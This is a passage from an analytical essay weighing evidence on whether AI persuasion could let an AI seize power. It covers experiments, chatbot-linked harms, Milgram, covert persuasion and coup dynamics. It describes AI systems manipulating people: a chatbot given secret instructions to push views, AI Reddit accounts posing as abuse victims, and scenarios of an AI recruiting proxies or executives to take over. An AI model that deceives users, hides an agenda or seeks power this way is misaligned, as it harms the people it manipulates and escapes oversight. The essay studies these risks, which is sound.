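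The premise therefore describes only part of how an AI could get people to act. It assumes that the AI first changes someone's mind and that the person then acts, but most of the extra signers needed no change of mind. This supports the takeover argument in that an AI can skip the difficult step of changing minds wherever it finds people who already agree with it. But few people already want an AI to take over, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI can get people who don't already agree with it to act.

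The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the September experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across eight persuasion strategies in March, it was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

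With only fifteen combinations and eight strategies, a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in September and from −0.6 to 0.8 in March, so a moderate link between the two effects could still exist. The correlation also compares versions of the AI, not people, so it doesn't show whether someone who changed their mind was more likely to sign. But it makes it risky to assume that the AI that changes opinions most would also be the best at getting people to act.

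In the last experiment of their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether persuasion leads to costly action. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's lead came from persuading donors to give more.

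The canvassers knew the cause well and were paid £140 an hour, so the result is good evidence that AI's advantage extends to at least one real action. But the action was very easy. The participants had only just received the pound, hardly anyone objects to Save the Children, and nobody was arguing the other side.

### How long the effects last

An AI's persuasion would have to last for it to gain followers rather than a single favour. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 *Science* study that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion produced by GPT-4o remained a month later.

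The longest follow-up so far comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants the same policy questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero and 1.5 points below the AI's.

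Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers. A small effect may have survived, but the margin of error rules out an AI lead over the canvassers of more than about five points, a third of the original lead. The researchers registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so it deserves slightly less weight.

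These figures suggest that the change in opinion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect had disappeared every month, about 0.01% would have been left after ten months, but a seventh remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but a small part of the change seems to last.

Some changes in belief may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and answer each person with evidence chosen for them. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

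*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern, a formal warning that stops short of a retraction. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset had made some of the reported values hard to reproduce, and that the three researchers then found that the paper and their analysis used different rules for screening participants. They say the findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main result may well be right, but the exact figures are not yet reliable.

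Even if the result holds up, it covers only two months, so it doesn't contradict the decline over ten months. The task was also different. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories failed because the evidence was not compelling or personal enough. Someone who hears a good answer to their main reason for believing the moon landing was faked may never hear a good rebuttal, whereas someone persuaded about rent control will meet opposing arguments in the next day's news. An AI trying to convince people of something false and important would also face opposing arguments, unless it controlled the news.

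How long persuasion lasts matters little when it leads to an act that is hard to undo. A signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest, and a bank transfer or a revealed password can be just as hard to take back. An AI that needed one irreversible act would have to persuade someone for only a few minutes, but one that needed an army, a party or a workforce would have to keep people persuaded for years, perhaps through repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or even increase the effect.

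### Cheap acts and costly ones

The September petition experiment gave participants several ways to help a cause, and some took more trouble than others.

| What participants could do | How much more they did after talking with a persuasive AI |
|---|---|
| Sign the petition | 12.8 points more likely |
| Leave a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 points more likely |
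| Give away part of their own bonus | 4.9% more of it, or about 8 pence |
| Click up to 100 times, to earn the organisation 3 pence a click | 2.3 more clicks, or about 7 pence |

The AI had the most effect where helping required almost nothing of people. Its effect on the dull clicking task was tiny, and it stopped being statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out a single petition, on child poverty. The four measures use different scales, so this isn't a clean test of whether the effect shrinks as the action becomes more demanding. Still, the pattern counts against treating signatures as evidence that an AI could get people to do much more demanding things.

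Participants in the petition study had chosen to join it and were asked to do something legal and respectable for a known charity or campaign. Someone whom an AI asks to falsify a safety report risks losing their job or going to prison, so they have a reason to be suspicious. They usually also have time to think or ask a friend. Getting an extra 13 or 20 people in a hundred to sign something is therefore very weak evidence of how many people an AI could get to commit a crime.

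A few experiments have come closer to testing choices that harm the person making them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI could steer 233 people towards harmful options in financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as settling a conflict. They concluded that people are susceptible. But ethical limits on such experiments make it easier to show that people come to favour a bad option than that they would go through with it.

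Defenders of the takeover argument have two good replies. One is that nobody would ask for treason in a first conversation. Cults and spies recruit people by first asking for trivial favours. In the March experiment, leading people from shared values to increasingly firm promises was among the more successful strategies, and raised signing by 20.6 points. But the whole sequence took place in one chat and ended in one easy act, so the experiment doesn't show that a signature can lead to a crime. A long sequence also gives people many chances to stop. If someone has an 80% chance of agreeing to each of ten steps, they have only an 11% chance of completing all ten. The real chance could be higher, because someone who has taken nine steps is often committed or compromised.

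The other reply, that an AI can lie to make a disastrous act look small and easy, is harder to answer. Clicking "approve" on a harmful software update takes no more effort than signing a petition, and an engineer who believes the update is routine has no conflict of interest to overcome. The evidence on low-effort acts is therefore more relevant to takeover by deception than to takeover by winning people over. It is still limited, because signing a petition doesn't require passing security checks or getting a second person's signature.

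### People who acted on a chatbot's encouragement

Some people have done terrible things after a chatbot encouraged them. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages, many romantic, with a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years in custody.

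Several families have also sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

The acts in these cases were more drastic than anything an experiment could test. They show that words on a screen can play a part in such acts, but they are much weaker evidence that a chatbot can make somebody commit one. Chail was seriously mentally ill and seems to have formed his plan before he started using the chatbot, which went along with it. His case is closer to the petitions, where the AI moved people who were already inclined to act, than to persuading someone unwilling.

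It is also hard to tell what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that size would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. Others may be alive because of what it wrote, but they don't appear in court records. A list of court cases therefore can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

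None of these chatbots is known to have pursued a goal of its own. Replika had no plan to kill the Queen and probably agreed with its user because agreeable companions keep their customers. A system that deliberately sought out unstable people and manipulated them could presumably do more damage. But it might gain little from them, since people in severe distress are often unpredictable and rarely hold positions of power.

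### A month of daily conversations

Chail had grown attached to his companion, and the best evidence on how such attachments form comes from AISI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

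Warmer versions made people about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, even though the warm versions lost most of their early lead in how engaging people found them. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

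The measure closest to action was reliance, which covered whether people acted on the AI's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss their problems with it. Warm versions of the AI raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal problems instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and that gap widened during the month. People were also very comfortable telling the AI personal things, whichever version they had, which would help a manipulator.

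So ordinary people can quickly become attached to a model far weaker than today's best. But missing an AI is very different from obeying it, and Kirk and colleagues never had the AI ask its users for a large sacrifice. Moderate warmth worked best, so an AI can't increase people's devotion just by being more affectionate. Four weeks is too short, though, to show what years of confiding in an AI might do.

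### Obeying without being convinced

The evidence above all concerns people who to some extent wanted to do what they did. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram showed that people sometimes act without wanting to. He told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person an electric shock after every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but 26 of the 40 men in the first published experiment went all the way to 450 volts.

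Many participants sweated, trembled and protested as they obeyed. Nobody had convinced them that torturing a stranger was right. If an AI could get this kind of obedience, the gap between opinion and action would give us little protection, because the AI wouldn't need to change anyone's opinion.

In Milgram's later experiments, obedience varied widely with the situation. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to 450 volts. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody did. Gina Perry and colleagues examined the archives and found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the original obedience rate is probably higher than the share of people who would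 knowingly hurt someone.

An AI in a chat window is most like the experimenter who gave orders by telephone. It isn't in the room, and its user can close the window, ask a colleague or consult a different AI. It also lacks the authority of a scientist at a famous university unless someone gives it such authority, as employers may well do. A warehouse worker who follows a scheduling program's instructions all day does so because the company requires it, not because the program is persuasive. If AIs come to manage large numbers of people, Milgram's experiments will be a better guide to the danger than debating contests, but the AIs' power would come mostly from the position humans had given them.

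### Rare responses among very many people

It is tempting to reason that if a chatbot has already helped to push one person into attempting murder, a cleverer one could do the same to anybody. A rough calculation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve, that they act if their willingness passes a certain threshold, and that a conversation with an AI raises everyone's willingness by the same amount. To lift petition signing from 21% to 40%, the AI would have to raise willingness by about 0.55 standard deviations. We can then apply the same push to acts that hardly anyone would do unprompted:

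| Share who would act without the AI | Share who would act after the same push | Share who would still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 6 in 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 13 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% |

The push multiplies the rarest acts the most. Among a billion users, the number of people willing to do the one-in-a-million act would rise from 1,000 to about 13,000. That would be a horrifying change, but practically everyone would still refuse. If the AI needed a particular person, such as the head of a power company, its chance would be about one in 75,000. If it needed only one of 1,000 suitably placed people, its chance would be about 1.3%.

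The assumptions are crude. The petition study found most of its effect on action among sympathisers, so the effect would probably be smaller for people who strongly object, and the real numbers would then be lower. An AI that spent years on one person, or hid what the act was for, might have a much larger effect than a seven-minute chat. But whatever the exact figures, finding someone who will act is different from reliably controlling a particular person. An AI with a billion users can wait to see who responds, and will end up with whoever is most suggestible. Reliable control requires choosing the person first and getting them to act at the right time, more than once if necessary. The documented cases all involve people who happened to respond, and none of them had special access to anything an AI would need.

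## Has persuasive AI moved people outside experiments?

The fourth premise is that an AI can reach the people it needs despite rival persuaders and public warnings. Most persuasion experiments can't test this, because the researchers pay people to take part. Nearly all the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns politics. It points to small effects or no detectable ones, but some of it is weaker than it first appears.

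### What a paid participant gives the persuader

A paid participant has agreed to read and answer what the AI writes, and nobody from the other side joins the chat to point out what the AI left out. The participant also has little reason to be suspicious, and PsyPost's report on one such study notes that the scientific setting may have made the AI seem more neutral. The public is warier. In a March 2026 survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about that year's midterms.

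Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts them with canvassing, where the canvasser first has to keep people from shutting the door. Simon likewise thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder than either. Simon expects these bottlenecks to limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that was very good at persuading people to quit smoking would still have to find smokers who wanted to talk to it.

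Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from political science. A voter has to *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. In other words:

people persuaded = people targeted × share who engage × share of those who change their minds

Most experiments ensure that nearly everyone engages with the AI, then measure how many of those people it convinces. But if only one person in a hundred engages, an AI that convinced everybody it talked to would still convince only 1% of its targets.

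### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

The best test of this gap comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the features of popular commercial ones and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of those two also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

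Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants rarely saw the covert chatbot's argument about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it bears on jobs, money and AI, which people often discuss, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically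 wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who saw the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

The comparison slightly favours open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it, whereas the effect of the covert remarks had often had weeks to fade. When they looked only at participants whose chats had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimate for those who encountered it rose to 0.14. This is a rough check, because participants' behaviour determined who was in the group, but it suggests that fading explains only part of the gap.

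The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. A company that wanted a larger effect could raise the subject more often or argue harder, but either would make it easier to catch. It could also train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try.

A side experiment on the same platform is more worrying. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant therefore has a much larger effect when the user is already discussing the subject. Steering a conversation towards basic income was difficult, but an AI wouldn't have to steer the conversation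 if an official asked it for advice on the decision it wanted to influence.

### People who ask for advice

More than a billion people now choose to talk to chatbots, and some bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. If 100 million Americans each had ten chatbot conversations that week, and the same shares applied, about five million conversations would have concerned elections or voting and about 100,000 would have included a request for a voting recommendation.

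The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request, from a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. Claude was trying to serve the voter's aim, and nothing suggests anyone had told it to favour Bass. Still, a chatbot that gave thousands of people the same answer could affect a close race without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views.

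Campaigns have begun competing to influence chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study recommending that campaigns state their candidates' positions clearly online, because chatbots draw on party platforms, campaign websites and YouTube clips. So a chatbot may pass on persuasive messages from whoever supplied its sources.

### Advertisements made with AI

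Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency could use a superhuman persuader, we should see the results, but that we don't. Tadepalli's first piece of evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. By Tadepalli's account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.

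Political campaigns are spending heavily on advertisements made or enhanced with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 of them by May, with about $20 million spent on them. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count in September to at least 164 and the spending to just under $80 million, 83% of it from Republican candidates or groups that supported them. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the spending at $137 million in mid-October. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that campaigns spent virtually nothing on such advertisements in the previous election cycle. These totals are probably too low, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and 69% of the advertisements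 on the September list didn't disclose it.

But we can learn very little about persuasive AI from this spending. Most of it presumably paid for showing the advertisements, not for making them. An advertisement made with AI also can't answer a viewer's objections, whereas AI beat the experts in conversation. The Republican defeat shows only that AI-made videos don't guarantee victory, since the party might have lost by more without them.

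### Text messages from chatbots

Chatbots that text voters are a fairer test. A person nearly always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Even candidates who dislike AI have tried these chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia and wanted to restrict data centres, used one. He called the decision probably the most complicated of his campaign.

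The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but few voters reply. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters did. In Wisconsin, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, a state Supreme Court candidate. The group gave its figures to Wisconsin Public Radio. A partner at Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, gave Javaid a typical reply rate and the firm's totals for the year.

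| Sender | Sent | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts | More than 1.1 million voters | More than 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, typical rate | Not stated | Not stated | 5–10% |
| Vector Political, 2026 totals by July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |

Vector Political's two rates don't match. This may be partly because one voter can receive several texts, but the firm also has a reason to quote the higher rate, since it sells the service.

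If a campaign texted 100,000 voters and 1.7% replied, it would hear from 1,700 people. Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, so the campaign would have 170 to 340 conversations of that length. If each had the same effect as the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters.

But an hour is a strict standard, because the median conversation in the contest with debaters and canvassers lasted 14 minutes. If all 1,700 people who answered had a conversation as effective as the one about basic income, the gain would be about 357 supporters. The realistic gain is probably between 36 and 357 for every 100,000 voters, and it would shrink as the effect faded. The same conversation with 100,000 paid participants would have produced 21,000 supporters.

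### The price of a persuaded voter

A low reply rate matters less if messages are cheap. Chen and colleagues simulated both steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded (Simon gives $48 to $75), compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods. A campaign with a million dollars could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, compared with about 10,000 without it. That saving would help a campaign, but it wouldn't give one side control of the electorate.

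The estimate may already be out of date because Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements made by humans. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter to between $24 and $38, since that figure is the cost of getting one person to talk to the model divided by the share of people who change their minds.

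This assumes that getting people's attention will keep costing the same. Chen and colleagues warn that campaigns can still expand traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion, and that cheap AI could make attention scarcer. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. An Ohio woman who sometimes gets five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed".

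### Covert propaganda

Foreign propagandists have strong motives and aren't bound by research ethics rules, so Tadepalli treats their failures as further evidence. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups that used ChatGPT in secret influence campaigns. The first report rated five operations on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Many of the operations OpenAI has documented used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

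This is good evidence that fluent text that is easy to produce doesn't create an audience. It is weaker evidence about what today's models could do in conversation, because the operations in the first report used much older models and mostly posted material for strangers rather than talking with them. The scale also measures how far an operation spread, not whether it changed people's minds. OpenAI can report only the operations that used its products and that it caught, so a group that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers wouldn't appear.

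Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but it is an impression, and someone persuaded by a fake account wouldn't know it was fake.

### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich reported great success in a covert test, in which they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, were more persuasive than about 98% of the real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the quality of the same model's arguments and placed it at only about the 78th percentile.

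One of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in any experiment, and some of them were discussing painful subjects with these invented people. The researchers gave up on publishing the study after a public outcry.

Linch considers the test unethical but, for that reason, more realistic than most. An AI trying to seize control would also lie, which laboratory rules usually forbid. The test also involved unpaid members of the public who could have ignored the accounts.

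Its success is still a poor guide to how an AI would do with the wider public. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want someone to challenge their opinion, and the forum expects them to respond, so the AI didn't have to get anyone's attention. The 98th percentile only ranks the AI against other users. If most users rarely change anyone's mind, an account could do better than nearly all of them and still fail with most of the people it addressed. A delta is easy to give, and doesn't show what the person believed a week later. Because the researchers never published the full study, others can't check how they made the comparison.

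### Could successful persuasion stay hidden?

The lack of famous cases is less reassuring than it seems, because a covert persuader that worked well would try to leave no evidence. Even legal users keep quiet. Firms that sell AI texting told Javaid that their clients would rather not go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later. It cites Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which seemed uninterested in data while relying heavily on digital advertising. But evidence that a campaign used a tool wouldn't show that the tool worked.

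Some campaign uses of AI would be invisible to voters even if campaigns admitted them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes software that simulates groups of voters so that a campaign can test an advertisement before running it. If this made the advertisement more persuasive, nothing in it would show voters that AI had helped.

Adoption may also be at an early stage. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026. New campaign tools often take several elections to spread, and campaigns need time to learn what works.

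These replies justify some caution, but they get weaker each year. Secretly persuading millions of people requires sending them messages, which some recipients keep. Velez and colleagues point out that an outsider can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political.

### Can election results settle the question?

Tadepalli's boldest argument is that if AI had been changing minds for the Republicans, there should have been a late swing towards them that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

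This doesn't tell us much. Polls would already reflect any persuasion that happened before the pollsters called. They also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as when pollsters misjudge who will vote. A four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction.

We can learn little from the Wisconsin result about whether AI persuaded voters. Even if all of the roughly 10,000 voters who replied had responded like participants in the open conversation, Taylor would have gained only about 2,100 supporters, too few to detect in the final count, whoever won.

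Election results can rule out only very large effects. An AI that could persuade almost anyone it contacted would have produced landslides that nothing else explained, and no such landslide is known. This is evidence that today's AI lacks that ability, but election results can't distinguish an AI that moves one voter in 200 from one that moves nobody.

A randomised trial could make that distinction, but the obvious design would need a very large sample. Suppose a campaign texted half of its target voters, chosen at random, and later surveyed everyone. If 1.7% of those texted replied, and the effect on each of them was 21 points, average support among all the texted voters would rise by only 0.36 points. By a standard calculation, the campaign would need survey answers from about 300,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise.

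It would be far easier to wait for voters to reply and then randomly give half of them a chat about something else. About 90 people in each group would then be enough to detect a 21-point effect. Several campaigns have had thousands of replies, so they could have run this test.

### How good is AI at persuasion in the real world?

In October 2026 Linch gave the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, though with moderate uncertainty. Linch reasoned that if anyone with an internet connection could use a persuader as good as a human professional, we would expect to see far more of its influence than we do. Linch therefore estimated that AI is more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional at their own job.

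The estimate is so much lower than the laboratory results partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly. The definition also covers skills such as holding the public's attention and building relationships, and there is little sign that AI is better than professionals at these.

The estimate also combines the AI's skill with how often people give it a chance to persuade them. Including both is reasonable, because a canvasser who argues well but can't get anyone to open the door is still bad at the job. But this means AI's real-world influence could grow quickly even without any improvement in the models, if people began to consult them on more of their important decisions.

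## Could persuading a few well-placed people be enough to seize power?

Nearly all the field evidence on AI persuasion concerns voters, and defenders of the takeover argument can answer that an AI wouldn't need to persuade voters. Small groups of soldiers have overthrown governments while most of the country was asleep. If a handful of leaders, officers or engineers, or a small and devoted movement, could deliver control, then Tadepalli's evidence that AI has had little effect on elections is irrelevant. This reply makes the fourth of the six premises easier to satisfy, because the AI has to reach far fewer people. But it also makes the argument depend mostly on the fifth premise, that what those people do amounts to control.

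### Proxies, companies and movements

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of its author's argument with a friend, who held that there is mostly an "efficient market for power", in which easy ways to seize it soon close because people notice strange events and push back. The author cited Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon in reply, and argued that a superintelligence could likewise gain power by picking ambitious humans to act for it, helping them rise, and putting more effort behind whoever was doing best. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build factories and weapons, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. That much power would be enough for an AI that needed humans only until it could replace them. The essay doesn't present this as a prediction, since its author expects a superintelligence to have quicker methods.

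One objection is that these men were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. The essay replies that an AI could also fail for years while waiting for an opening. It adds that ruthless political ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, so this ambition must help people gain power.

Persuading a few well-placed people would probably help an AI seize power, but we can't infer much from this about its odds of success. Suppose 5,000 people in a country have Lenin's ambition and one of them becomes dictator. Each had a one in 5,000 chance, so an AI that backed 100 of them would have a 2% chance of backing the winner. If its help made each of the 100 ten times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to 20%. That is alarmingly high, but 100 ambitious and unscrupulous people would also know that someone was helping them.

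The essay also describes a shorter route, in which an AI would first target the heads of the companies that build AI. They have good reason to think well of what they have made, and their models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to about a billion people. Persuading one chief executive might therefore help the AI more than a mass movement would.

The chief executive of an AI company would still have to deal with a government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, but gives only about 8% to routes through the leader of an AI company, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, and they assume that AIs reliably obey whoever controls them, so they concern power-hungry humans. But the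 same obstacle should apply to a power-hungry AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) points out that the two dangers have nearly the same structure, except that in one the AI seizes power for itself and in the other for a small group. A government that could stop an ambitious chief executive could probably also stop one whom an AI had persuaded.

Persuasion might instead produce a devoted minority. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagined software well short of a general AI, such as chatbots, news feeds, and "coaches" that advise a human on winning over a particular person. Kokotajlo expected people to use these tools on themselves, to strengthen beliefs they already held. The movements with the best tools would keep their members and gain new ones, leaving the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies. Kokotajlo thought that progress would be gradual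 and that defences would improve too, and gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than making AI safe in the usual sense.

Small movements have taken over countries. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the election just after they seized power in 1917, and they closed the elected assembly in January 1918. But one critic of Kokotajlo's essay observed that people recruiting for a bizarre cause, such as filling the world with paperclips, would lose out to people with a more attractive one, and Kokotajlo agreed. An AI with aims that repel humans would therefore have to hide them from its own followers. If it only helped a human movement pursue human aims, the result might be dreadful, but the movement would be in control, not the AI.

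Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important things for people in AI safety to watch, and complains that they mostly treat it as one of many. Linch's broad definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect *others* to do, and research on coups suggests that a little influence can have the most effect when it changes these expectations.

### Why officers join a coup

About half of all coups fail. To find out which ones, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power* and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups.

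Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two older views that Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The other treats it as a violent election, in which officers back the side they believe in. Singh sees it as a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision. They said they had backed the side that seemed likely to win, for their own sake and because they didn't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause.

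A small example shows why expectations can matter more than loyalties. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 points. He mildly prefers the government, so siding with it is worth another 2 points to him whoever wins. If he thinks that the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he joins it when

10*p* > 10(1 − *p*) + 2

which means when *p* is above 0.6. The same sum for officers with other sympathies gives this:

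| The officer's sympathies | Chance of success needed before he joins | If he expects 30% | If he expects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly for the plotters (2 points) | 40% | Stays out | Joins |
| Neutral | 50% | Stays out | Joins |
| Mildly for the government (2 points) | 60% | Stays out | Joins |
| Strongly for the government (6 points) | 80% | Stays out | Stays out |

Suppose an officer thinks a coup has a 30% chance of succeeding. Even if a persuader made him a mild supporter of the plotters, he would stay out. But if news that the coup was succeeding raised his estimate to 70%, he would join without changing his loyalties. If most of his colleagues heard the same news and reasoned the same way, the coup would succeed and the news would come true, even if the plotters had invented it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

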